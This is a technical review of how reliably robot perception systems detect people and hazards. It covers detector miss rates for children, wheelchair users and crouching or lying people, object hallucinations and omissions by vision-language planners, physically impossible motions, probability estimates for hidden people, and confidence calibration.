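The figures for single joints overlap, because anything that hides a knee usually hides the ankle too. The IoU rule may also inflate them. If the hand-drawn box includes legs hidden behind a parked car and the detector's box covers only the head and chest, the IoU can fall below 0.5. Some of the people counted as missed may therefore have been detected with a box that was too short. This error is much less serious than a complete miss, provided the robot keeps its distance from the whole person and not just the box.

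### Children

An earlier study, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), labelled the people in a set of urban photographs as children or adults and compared the results of 33 detection methods. Twenty-seven of the methods, including all of the 24 best, had a higher miss rate for children than for adults. On average, the rate for children was 1.3 times the rate for adults.

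The paper gives the average gap as "0.04 percentage points", but the 0.04 must be a fraction, which makes the gap about 4 percentage points. If a miss rate 1.3 times as high as the adult rate were only 0.04 points higher, the methods would be missing about 0.13% of adults, yet the paper counts any method that misses fewer than 30% of people among the best. The test included only about 41 children, 7% of its 589 people, and one person did all the labelling. The statistical test compared the methods with each other, so it can't show how much the gap would change with a different 41 children.

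*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test, of eight neural-network detectors on four sets of images taken from cars. Two people independently labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, and a third settled disagreements. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. The gap is 20.14 percentage points, not "20.14% higher" as the paper describes it, and the children's rate is 1.85 times the adults'. All eight detectors had a higher miss rate for children on all four data sets, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set.

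The relative gap was widest for the detectors that were best overall. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a rate about five times as high. CSP missed more of both, at 37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children. A low overall miss rate therefore doesn't show that a detector finds children. Both rates rose in the dark, from 18.8% of adults and 41.3% of children by day to 37.7% and 63.2% at night, although the night data included only about 70 children. All of these people were at least 50 pixels tall in the image, with little or nothing in front of them, so the results do not cover a child half behind a counter.

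In the earlier worked example, the robot had a 20% chance of missing a child when it looked. If the miss rate were 43.9%, the chance that a child was behind the counter after the robot detected nobody would rise from 3.1% to 6.5%.

Two newer tests did not compare how well systems detect children and adults. Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied nearly ten times as many pedestrians as Li and colleagues but did not group them by age. The American motoring organisation AAA tested emergency braking in complete cars, using an adult-sized dummy. According to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025), the systems failed to detect the dummy about 40% of the time after dark, and high-visibility clothing sometimes made detection less likely. The figures for children come from detectors that are several years old. A current detector may have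 a smaller gap between children and adults, but its builder would have to measure the gap to know.

### Wheelchairs and canes

Developers' training images rarely include people who use mobility aids. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reported that people with disabilities were absent from the large data sets of the time. DREDF (2025), an American disability-rights organisation, says that training data for self-driving cars still often leave out wheelchair users.

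Tests in this area mostly report average precision (AP) instead of a miss rate. AP combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct, over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 100. It does not convert into a miss rate, but it allows comparisons between groups in the same test. Zhang and colleagues collected 383 real images showing 264 people in wheelchairs and 209 people with canes, and tested models that trace each person's outline. A model trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, had an AP of 48.8 for people without these aids and 22.5 for wheelchair users. For a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of only street scenes taken from a car, the figures were 35.7 and 4.5.

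Both models did better on cane users than on anyone else, probably because the images tended to show them alone and in the centre. But even after training on images of canes, the models' AP for the canes themselves stayed below 2. Two years later, *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (Ohn-Bar, 2023) reported a best result of 8% on canes in an open competition. A robot that detects a blind person but not their cane could still drive into the cane.

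In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used detector on 2,464 real images of wheelchair users. Its AP was 71.5 when a match required an IoU of at least 0.5, but 28.5 when it required at least 0.75, so the detector was locating many of these people only roughly. It missed others completely, including a wheelchair dancer.

More recent work on wheelchairs and vehicles may address a different problem. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), for example, is about distinguishing powered chairs from manual ones so that a vehicle can prepare for boarding. A good result on that task would not show that a moving vehicle detects the person in the chair.

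### People lying, crouching or bending

Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that pedestrians with a bent knee were easier to detect, but this doesn't show that detectors will work well on someone crouching, because their category starts at a bend of 12° and so consists largely of people walking. Someone lying on the floor also has a bounding box that is wider than it is tall, unlike nearly every box in a street scene.

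*Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes a data set for farm vehicles that deliberately includes such people. Its makers filmed people falling into the path between rows of fruit trees, mannequins placed on the ground, and workers on ladders. These unusual poses make up about a sixth of the apple-orchard data and a seventeenth of the orange-grove data. Grass and weeds partly cover the mannequins, much as a table leg or a dropped towel might partly cover a child on a kitchen floor.

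For indoor robots, *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017) describes images from a colour-and-depth camera, some of them taken in a cluttered room with a sofa and glass surfaces. One part of the data shows ten people, each in twelve lying positions. A person counts as found if the detection is within 1 metre of their true position. That is accurate enough for sending help to someone who has fallen, but not for steering a hot pan past them.

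Factory workers also bend into machines or kneel to repair them, and street images are little help in judging how well a detector finds people in these positions. The AAA result gives factory owners another reason to test detectors under their own conditions, because many workers wear high-visibility clothing and a builder might assume that it always helps detection.

### Why the misses are uneven

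Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children appear small in the image. Neither the children nor the undetected people in their data had boxes more than 400 pixels high or 200 wide. But many adults also fit in a box of that size, and the paper does not compare children with adults of the same pixel height, so size could explain all or only part of the gap. Size does not explain the effects of posture. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis with only people taller than 110 pixels, every difference was in the same direction as before, and the average gap for leg posture changed by 0.11 points.

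The best-supported explanation for why detectors miss wheelchair users is a shortage of training examples. Huang and colleagues gave the same detector extra training on two kinds of computer-generated images. Training on about 65,000 images of standing and walking people lowered its AP for wheelchair users from 35.2 to 31.0, averaged over several IoU requirements. Training on a similar number of images of people in wheelchairs raised it to about 69, so the improvement came from the wheelchair images and not merely from more training.

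There is less evidence for children because the test images included few of them. To check whether this had distorted their result, Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images, and the detection gap between adults and children remained. This makes the measurement more credible, but it doesn't show how training on more images of children would affect the gap, because the detectors weren't retrained.

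Rarity can't be the whole explanation either. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data, people with straight arms were three times as common as people with bent elbows, but the detectors missed them more often. Most of those detectors had trained on similar street scenes. The outline may matter, since a person with straight arms and legs together looks a little like a post, though the paper did not test this. Outline and rarity can also both contribute. A wheelchair covers part of the hips and legs, and the miss rate for pedestrians rose most when those parts were not visible. A detector with few wheelchairs in its training images has also had little chance to learn what a person in one looks like.

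### Remedies and their gains

Replacing a poor detector can help more than improving it. At a threshold of 0.25, switching from ALFNet to Cascade R-CNN would cut the overall miss rate from 34.1% to 5.6%, and Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest differences between postures. However, Cascade R-CNN examines an image in two stages, and Li and colleagues note that two-stage detectors are generally slower than single-pass ones. On a moving robot, a slower detector may report a child later. Switching detectors would also leave the large relative gap between children and adults.

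Extra training on ordinary pedestrian images gave mixed results. It lowered the smaller YOLOv12's overall miss rate at thresholds of 0 and 0.75 but raised it by 2 to 3 points at 0.25 and 0.5, which a robot is more likely to use. After the training, hiding the left ankle added 21 points to the miss rate at a threshold of 0.25, down from 33. The difference in miss rate between people seen from the side and people seen from behind grew from 3.7 points to 7.9. Anyone who retrains a detector to help one group should therefore measure the miss rates for other groups again.

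Synthetic images gave the largest gains for wheelchair users. Huang and colleagues' best training mixture raised average precision (AP) from 71.5 to 90.8 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 28.5 to 82.8 at 0.75. They placed animated people in virtual wheelchairs and randomized the lighting, backgrounds and objects blocking the view. Wheelchair users rated the movements, and the researchers removed the tenth that seemed least natural. Using real photographs as backgrounds worked less well than using plain textures or computer-generated rooms. The detector could still barely detect the smallest people in the images, with an AP of 3.2. The virtual people all had four complete limbs. The test images were chosen because they contained wheelchair users, so the test didn't measure whether retraining made the detector worse at finding standing people.

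In *X-World* the gain from synthetic images was much smaller. Training only on simulated streets reduced the COCO model's AP for wheelchair users in real images from 22.5 to 5.1. Training on real images of people with mobility aids raised it to 28.2, and adding the simulated images raised it to 30.3. With the combined training, the AP for other people dropped from 48.8 to 38.5. The retrained models also had to classify each person by type, a harder task that may explain part of the drop. The two projects used different models, images and scoring, so it is hard to say why synthetic images alone worked so well in one and so badly in the other. A builder who uses synthetic images needs real images of the same group for testing.

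Lowering the threshold requires no retraining but causes more false alarms. A robot can limit their effect by using two thresholds, for example slowing down for any box above 0.25 but reporting a person to the planner only above 0.5. In a dark kitchen, a home robot can turn on the light. Li and colleagues propose brightening dark images before detection, but their figures compare day with night and do not test whether brightening helps.

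Other sensors can also help if the robot combines them carefully. *Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (2021) compared detectors in two industrial scenes using the F1 score, which balances people found against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A 3D laser scanner and a colour-and-depth camera together scored 0.93. Adding a 2D laser scanner lowered that to 0.89, while using the 3D scanner only outside the camera's view raised it to 0.94. Because F1 weights false alarms and misses about equally, a combination with a slightly lower score could still be safer for a robot carrying a hot pan if it missed fewer people.

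### From the road to the kitchen

Some of the road findings should hold indoors. The miss rate will rise with the threshold wherever the robot works, and legs hidden behind a counter or table are likely to remain a problem. The percentages probably won't carry over. People in a kitchen are closer and look larger, which should help with children if size is the main cause of the gap. They are also more likely to be sitting, crawling or partly outside the image. *Human keypoint detection for close proximity human-robot interaction* (2022) points out that a humanoid robot with cameras on its body often has only parts of a nearby person in view, a situation that required a new data set. A toddler at the robot's wheels might appear as the top of a head, or be below the image.

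The industrial comparison shows how much a change of scene can affect a detector, even within one kind of workplace. A 3D laser detector trained on road data had an AP of 87.8 in a busy scene and 67.0 in a storage area. A 2D laser detector trained on DROW, a data set made for detecting wheelchairs, had APs of 74.4 and 91.2 in the same scenes. A builder who tested only in the busy scene would have chosen the detector that did worse in the storage area. The wheelchair results in *X-World* suggest that varied training data helps, since the model trained on everyday photographs had five times the AP of the one trained only on street scenes.

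For the kitchen robot, testers should measure the detector's miss rate with the threshold, camera height and lighting the robot will have in use. They should report separate figures for toddlers sitting and crawling, adults lying down or kneeling, wheelchair users, and people visible only above the counter. Child-sized dummies can replace children in tests near hot pans if the detector scores them much as it scores real children in safe conditions. Testers should also mark where each person is on the floor, because the detector can box a person correctly in the image and still get the distance wrong. Each group needs enough trials to support its own figure, since a handful of wheelchair users among hundreds of standing adults would barely change the average even if the detector missed all of them.

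## Checking for objects a vision-language model invents or leaves out

A person detector can't report a trivet or a lit burner, so many robots also use a vision-language model to describe the scene and plan the task. That model may report or plan around an object or state that isn't in the scene, which is called a hallucination. It may also fail to report something that is present and visible, which is called an omission.

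Hallucinations and omissions lead to different kinds of harm. After a hallucination, the robot acts on an object that isn't there. For example, it might put a hot pan down on a nonexistent trivet and scorch the table. After an omission, the robot carries on despite a visible hazard, such as a tea towel beside a lit burner. A robot often discovers a hallucination when its gripper closes on nothing, but it may not notice an omitted towel until the towel catches fire.

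### Why models invent and omit

Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two Causes, Not One* that leaving out objects and inventing them have separate causes. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023. One image shows a person holding a spoon, but the model answered that there was no spoon. The parts of the network that locate objects had still given the most weight to the right spot, so the model seems to have detected the spoon, but with too little confidence to report it. Another image shows a toilet but no sink, and the model answered that there was a sink. Toilets and sinks often appear together in training images, and the researchers infer that the model had learned to treat part of a toilet as evidence of a sink.

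They then altered the weights. Adding weight to regions the model already weighted heavily produced more "yes" answers, and adding it elsewhere produced more "no" answers, whether or not the object was there. This is much like moving a detector's confidence threshold. An existing correction method, which compares the model's answers for an image and a distorted copy, reduced omissions but caused more hallucinations, so a builder who fixes one error should measure the other again.

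A request can also prompt a hallucination if its wording presupposes an object. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) includes a question about how many menu cards an image shows. The image shows none, but older models gave answers such as six and eight. The instruction "Put the pan on the trivet" presupposes a trivet in the same way.

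Expectations about familiar objects also cause errors. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models images of objects with an expected part removed. The models tended to report that the part was there, and some described its attributes. A robot with this fault could plan to grip a pan by a handle that has broken off. The test is a small diagnostic, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in a home.

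### Counting hallucinations with CHAIR and POPE

Researchers developed both of the common measures for image descriptions and later applied them to robot plans. CHAIR stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance:

CHAIR = mentioned objects that are not in the scene ÷ all mentioned objects

POPE, or Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, uses yes-or-no questions about particular objects. The version used for robot plans counts only absent objects:

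POPE = absent objects that the plan mentions ÷ absent objects the tester asks about

Suppose the kitchen contains a bottle, bucket, stove, pan, counter and table. The plan mentions the bottle, bucket, pan and table, plus a trivet and an oven glove that aren't there. Two of its six objects are hallucinated, so CHAIR is 33%. If the plan also mentioned the stove and the counter, CHAIR would fall to 25% with the same two errors, so a long plan can look better than a short one. For POPE, the tester lists five absent objects: the trivet, the oven glove, a kettle, a dishwasher and a toaster. The plan mentions two of them, so POPE is 40%. This score depends on which absent objects the tester chose, but not on the plan's length.

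Neither formula counts omissions. A plan that left out a child in plain view would score a perfect 0% on both if every object it mentioned was real. Measuring omissions requires a list of what is present and a count of how many items on it the model fails to report, as with a detector's miss rate.

### When the task does not match the scene

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, used CHAIR and POPE to test 12 language models on 2,574 prompts from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each prompt contained an instruction and a written list of the objects in the scene, with their states. The model had to turn these into a formal goal, such as "the soap is inside the washing machine", for other software to carry out. The researchers created four kinds of mismatch:

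- **Extra object:** they added something absent to the instruction, as in "Be sure not to bump into the printer".
- **Missing object:** they removed something the task needs from the scene.
- **Renamed object:** they replaced names in the scene with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket".
- **Unrelated scene:** they replaced every object in the scene with objects from somewhere else.

The table gives CHAIR for objects in VirtualHome, for some of the models.

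| Model | Original prompt | Extra object | Missing object | Renamed object | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
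| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The paper reports hallucination rates up to 40 times those for the original prompts. Some ratios in its results are larger, including 72 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash in an unrelated scene, but mainly because the original rates were close to zero, so the percentages are more useful to a builder. Rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions spell out more of the task, although Gemma-2-9B still reached 73.1% in unrelated scenes.

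Not all of these errors would be dangerous. When the instruction mentioned an absent printer, one model set the goal of not touching the printer, which counts as a hallucination but wouldn't change what the robot does. Writing "bucket" for "pail" matters only if the next program needs an exact match. Inventing the washing machine is more serious because the robot may try to use it. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing, models tended to invent the machine but not the soap. The researchers attribute this to certain objects usually occurring together.

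A plan can also be dangerous without containing a hallucination. In one case, the model was told to turn on a washing machine in a scene that contained only a bathroom and a shower, and it set the goal of turning on the shower. CHAIR would be 0% because the shower was real. In another case, the model correctly noted that there was no cat to pick up, then chose to pick up some clothes. A kitchen robot that can't find the bucket might empty the bottle into a saucepan. Checking that every object in a plan exists would not catch these substitutions, so the robot also needs to check that the objects are the ones the person asked for.

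The test's main limitation is its use of written object lists, which remove most of the difficulty of seeing and are complete by design. A robot's list covers only what it has observed, so a dishwasher missing from the list may just be in the next room. In a small additional test, Chakraborty and colleagues gave images to three vision-language models and found higher POPE rates than with written lists. All the models in the study are now old.

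### Results for newer models

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* tested six models on real images, including GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which is designed for planning robot tasks. When an instruction named an object missing from the image, the models held back from acting in only 41.3% of cases. This was their best result among eight kinds of unsuitable instruction.

The researchers then had a smaller model sort GPT 5.4's failures by type. It classified 430 as invented targets, meaning the plan included a specific object that the image gave no evidence for. In another 702, the plan treated an uncertain identification as confirmed. In 287, the plan included a search but assumed the search would succeed. Searching is often sensible for a robot that can move, provided the plan covers what to do if the robot finds nothing.

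Asking GPT 5.4 to reason for longer made it hold back less often. In HEAL, turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode also made it hallucinate more when objects were missing, though less when they were renamed. Extra reasoning probably helps a model find some way to complete the task, even when it should stop.

Newer models have since replaced these too, but the results show that the problem persisted in images and in models released in 2026. They don't include a CHAIR rate to compare with HEAL's, because *The Yes-Man Syndrome* measured whether a model abstained, not how many objects it invented.

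### Shorter instructions

People usually leave out details that seem obvious. *VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects robots, using 1,303 pairs of instructions in a household simulator. Each pair had a detailed version and a shorter one, such as "heat the bread with the microwave" and "heat the bread". Three people had to agree that both versions meant the same thing and were clear in the simulated scene.

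For six systems, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the shorter wording reduced the success rate by an average of 8 percentage points, or about a fifth. GPT-4o fell from 49.1% to 39.5%. The share of empty plans rose by 5.5 points on average, so in some of the failures the robot did nothing. The effect was larger with a real robot arm, where success fell from 77.8% to 45.9% over 270 trials.

This test measures sensitivity to wording and doesn't count hallucinated objects. Some of its shorter instructions also seem to leave out information. For example, "Put the earphones on the table" no longer specifies that there are two, or that they are on the red and blue cubes. The paper's finding that performance drops more for larger models is also weak, because the smallest model succeeded only 1.9% of the time with full instructions and so had little room to get worse.

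Telling Qwen2.5-VL-72B to focus on the target object and its final state, and not to assume missing details, cut the relative drop from 34.7% to 11.3%. But it also lowered success with full instructions from 43.5% to 40.0%. For the kitchen robot, testers should try "empty that and bring the pan over" as well as the carefully worded request.

### Hazards left out of the report

There is less evidence on omitted hazards than on invented objects. The most direct test is *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), whose current version includes results for GPT-5.5. A simulated robot has 20 steps to move around a room and report hazards from its own camera images. The 1,000 tasks contain 3,000 hazards, such as paper near a lit stove or a knife within a child's reach. The table gives the share of hazards that each system reported correctly. The last two rows show a small model before and after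 training for this task. The human figures come from one person inspecting 50 tasks.

| Inspector | All | Trip | Falling object | Fire | Child safety | Electric shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.0% | 100% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 57.1% | 14.5% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 28.7% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 29.9% | 39.8% | 11.3% | 43.3% | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 17.8% | 37.0% | 4.1% | 8.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% |
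| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 37.1% | 49.3% | 14.9% | 51.0% | 23.6% | 27.7% |

GPT-5.5 failed to report 91% of the fire hazards, and only 30.4% of the hazards it did report matched one on the test's list. The other 70% may not all have been hallucinations, because some could have been real objects that the test's makers didn't consider dangerous.

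These figures overstate how often a model leaves out hazards it has seen, because they also count hazards the robot never brought into view. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot and walked very little. The test can't distinguish a towel the model saw but didn't report from one around the corner. GPT-5.5 also helped select the hazards and judged whether reports matched them, which could have affected the scores.

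In the small model's training examples, the written reasoning could only justify exploring, and could not name the hazard, until a clue to it appeared in the camera image. Without that rule, the model might have learned to report dangers it had no evidence for.

In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found both errors when they prompted general models to look for risks in household tasks. Their specially trained model improved the rate of correctly matched risks by over 30% compared with the models it was built from, and raised fewer needless objections.

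### Motions that are physically impossible

A robot can describe a scene correctly and still generate a motion that would pass through a counter. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define an action hallucination as a motion that would break physical laws or the limits of the robot or its surroundings. Their analysis assumes that the model knows the true state of the scene, so these errors are in addition to any perception errors.

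Many vision-language-action models start with random numbers, written z, and convert them into a motion. Suppose the robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right. Some values of z produce a left-hand path and others a right-hand one. The argument then has three steps:

1. The random numbers can change gradually from any value to any other, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the motion.
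2. Moving gradually from a "left" value to a "right" value must therefore pass through motions in between, and those hit the island.
3. Values close to a colliding one also produce collisions, so the chance of drawing one is greater than zero.

The paper also gives a lower limit on that chance. Let 2W be the gap between the two groups of safe motions, and let L be the fastest rate at which the motion can change as z changes. If z follows a normal distribution and both routes are equally likely, the limit simplifies to

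probability of an impossible motion ≥ 2Φ(W/L) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If W/L is 0.1, at least 8% of the motions are impossible. If it is 0.01, the minimum is 0.8%. More training data can't bring the rate to zero while the assumptions hold, though a model that switches sharply between routes can make it very small. A model can avoid the problem by always going left, or by choosing a side first and only then generating the path.

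Gripping a pan handle is difficult for a different reason, because only a narrow range of motions works. If the model's motions vary too much, most will fall outside that range. Soh and Lim show that generating a motion through repeated small corrections helps, and that the number of corrections needed grows slowly as the required precision increases. The remaining errors add up over long tasks. If each step has a 99% chance of a useful motion, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time.

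These results concern the motions a model proposes. A safety filter can still block a path through the island, but it needs an accurate position for the island, and someone has to decide what the robot does after it stops.

### Comparing the checks

The tests measure different things, so the table shows how each check changed the results of its own test. The POPE rows for self-correction cover three small language models, and those for the added object list cover three small vision-language models.

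| Check | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction after general advice, extra object | POPE | 61–81% | 46–65% |
| Self-correction after general advice, unrelated scene | POPE | 66–71% | 55–61% |
| Self-correction after naming each invented object, extra object | POPE | 61–81% | 0–5% |
| Self-correction after naming each invented object, unrelated scene | POPE | 66–71% | 25–42% |
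| Written object list added to the image, extra object | POPE | 32–47% | 24–36% |
| Moving and turning instead of using one view | F1 for hazards | 18–25% | 31–45% |
| Prompt that allows the model to hold back | Unsuitable instructions declined | 15–18% | 88–91% |

Self-correction worked far better when the feedback named the invented objects. Chakraborty and colleagues knew what was in each scene, but a robot would need a second detector to supply that information. If that detector missed a real bucket, the feedback would wrongly call for removing the bucket from the plan. Even accurate feedback may not be enough, because Guo and colleagues found that models sometimes reported a missing part as present despite contrary evidence from an external tool. An ordinary program that the model cannot override should therefore compare the plan with the detector's list and stop the robot if the two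 conflict.

Asking a separate question about each object takes little effort, but none of these studies measured how many of a robot's errors it would catch. Direct questions can themselves produce both omissions and hallucinations, as the spoon and the sink in Si and colleagues' images show. The wording should at least not assume that the object is present, so "Is there a trivet on the table?" is better than "Where is the trivet?"

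A second viewpoint is the only check in the table with a measured benefit for finding hazards. GPT-5.5's F1 score rose from 23.0% with a single view to 30.8% when it could turn and walk, and the specially trained small model's rose from 24.8% to 45.3%. Extra views evidently help most when the model is good at choosing where to go and what to look for.

The prompt that allowed models to decline had the largest effect, but the models should have declined every instruction in that test, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. Builders need to test the same prompt on ordinary requests to see whether it makes models refuse those too. Training models to reject impossible tasks raises the same concern.

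Generating new plans until one passes a check can undo the benefit of checking. Soh and Lim point out that every new plan is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans, it has an 18% chance of accepting at least one bad plan out of twenty.

The kitchen robot's rule for combining reports should depend on which error is worse. Before the robot grips or pours, both the planner and the detector should report that the object is there. If either reports a hazard, the robot should slow down or look again. Suppose the detector misses 20% of visible children and the vision-language model omits 30%. If the errors were independent, both would fail for 6% of children. But both use the same camera image, so they may miss the same children. If the model omitted every child the detector missed, the figure would be 20%. A second camera angle could make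 shared errors less likely if it shows the part of the floor where the child is.

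## Estimating whether an unseen person or hazard is there

A child may still be on the floor when the detector and the vision-language model both report that it is empty. The robot can calculate how likely this is from three numbers: the prior, which is the probability that a child is there before the robot looks, the detector's miss rate, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports someone when the floor is empty.

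Suppose the prior is 5%, the miss rate 20% and the false-alarm rate 2%. Over 1,000 trips past the counter, a child would be behind it on 50, and the detector would miss the child on 10 of those. On the other 950 trips, it would report nobody 931 times. The detector would therefore report nobody on 941 trips in total, and a child would be there on 10 of them, or about 1.1%.

That calculation assumes a clear view of the whole area. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, give formulas for a partial view, where v is the visible share of the area:

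P(nobody detected | child) = (1 − v) + v × miss rate

P(nobody detected | empty floor) = 1 − v × false-alarm rate

If half the floor behind the counter is hidden, the probability of a clear image is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if a child is there and 0.99 if not. The chance that a child is there after a clear image is then 0.05 × 0.6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.99), or about 3.1%. Even a perfect detector could not get it below about 2.6% from that spot, because half of the original 5% is the chance that a child is in the hidden half.

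Kim and colleagues had their robot search for household objects and set both error rates to 1% by hand. A robot builder should instead use rates measured for the people most at risk.

### Keeping a possible person in the belief

Existence uncertainty is doubt about whether a person or hazard is there at all, not where exactly it is. Software that stores only a position and a margin of error cannot represent this doubt. *Histogram-Probabilistic Multi-Hypothesis Tracking with Integrated Target Existence* (2025) gives each possible target a probability of existing and updates it by Bayes' rule. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts each object's chance of detection for other objects that may be in front of it. When a toddler walks behind an adult, the missing detections are then weaker evidence that the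 toddler is gone.

A robot's estimate of the probability that someone is hidden can also fall when it shouldn't. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a car passing an obstacle that might hide a pedestrian. The software kept a set of imagined scenes, some with a pedestrian and some without, and predicted how each imagined pedestrian would move. After a few moments, those predictions had the pedestrians stepping into view. The car detected nobody, so the software discarded the scenes with pedestrians, although a real pedestrian could have waited. The estimated probability fell to zero while the view was still blocked, and the car sped up and hit the pedestrian.

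One remedy keeps returning an imagined pedestrian to the starting position while that position stays hidden and nobody has appeared. A kitchen robot that expects children to crawl needs a similar rule, because a child who sits still may remain out of sight.

### Why repeated images help less than they seem to

A detector that misses 20% of children would miss a child in ten looks with probability 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, only if each look were independent. A camera can take ten images in a third of a second, and in all ten the child will be in the same posture behind the same counter. If the view is blocked, or the detector has not learned the child's body shape, it will miss the child in all ten.

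Suppose the detector never recognises 5% of children because of how they are sitting, and misses the rest independently in each image, often enough that it misses 20% overall. One look still fails 20% of the time, so a test on single images would give the same result as before. But all ten looks now miss a child 5% of the time, half a million times as often as if every miss were independent. Starting from a 5% prior, ten images with no detection leave about a 0.3% chance that a child is there, whereas the calculation that assumes independence gives about one in 150 million.

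*Occlusion-Aware Ground Target Search by a UAV in an Urban Environment* (2025) accounts for blocked views by multiplying a drone's detection probability by a term for whether the target would be visible from the drone's position. If the target would be hidden, another image from the same position doesn't change the estimate. The effect of an unfamiliar body shape is harder to model, but testers can measure it by recording short sequences and calculating the share of people the detector misses in every frame. The robot should apply that miss rate to a一 burst of images as a whole, and count a new look only when something relevant has changed, such as the viewpoint, the lighting or the type of sensor.

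### What a detector's score means

When the detector does report something, such as the shoe that scored 0.4, the robot needs to know what the score is worth. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct. To measure this, testers sort the boxes into groups with similar scores and calculate

calibration error = Σ (group's share of all boxes) × |average score − share correct|

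Suppose a detector reports 200 boxes with an average score of 0.9, of which 160 are correct, and 100 boxes with an average score of 0.5, of which 50 are correct. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0. The first group contains two-thirds of the boxes, so the calibration error is two-thirds of 0.1, or about 6.7%. This figure doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. It also covers only the boxes that the detector reported, so a detector that missed every toddler could still be perfectly calibrated.

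Developers can correct the scores after training, using labelled examples that the detector has not trained on. Temperature scaling, for instance, takes the number from which the network computes its score and divides it by a constant, so a constant of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75. Isotonic regression fits a rising step curve that maps each score to the share of detections that were correct.

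These corrections work less well in unfamiliar scenes. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested a camera detector and a laser detector for cars on normal data and on data corrupted in ten ways, such as by heavy snow. They also trained and corrected the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The table gives the calibration errors, with results for their own method in the last column. That method also adjusts a detection's score according to how closely it resembles correct detections from training.

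| Detector and test data | Original scores | Isotonic regression | With resemblance to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, normal | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Laser, normal | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Laser, corrupted | 22.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |

Corrupted sensor data multiplied the corrected camera detector's error by 2.5 and the corrected laser detector's by almost 4. The versions in the table, which had a separate correction for each type of object, still had much lower errors than the original scores, so the paper is too pessimistic about them when it describes corrected detectors as falling back close to the uncorrected level. The new method helped considerably in Singapore but very little with corrupted data. The test also allows a large position error for a kitchen. It accepts a detection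 up to 2 metres from the object's true centre, which could put a child on the wrong side of the counter.

Image classifiers have the same weakness. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a model calibrated on handwritten digits and photographed house numbers had about ten times the calibration error on a third collection of digits. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, points out that standard corrections assume labelled examples from the same kind of scene. A manufacturer that corrects its detector's confidence scores in a test kitchen therefore has little reason to trust them in a customer's home until someone labels images from similar homes.

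### Confidence in vision-language models

Vision-language models can be confident and wrong even on ordinary photographs. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to run on a small computer, using 2,000 questions about images. The model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities of the words in its answers, was at least 0.9 every time and averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. No confidence threshold could usefully separate right answers from wrong ones. Word probabilities partly measure how fluent an answer is, so they may be a poor guide to whether it is true.

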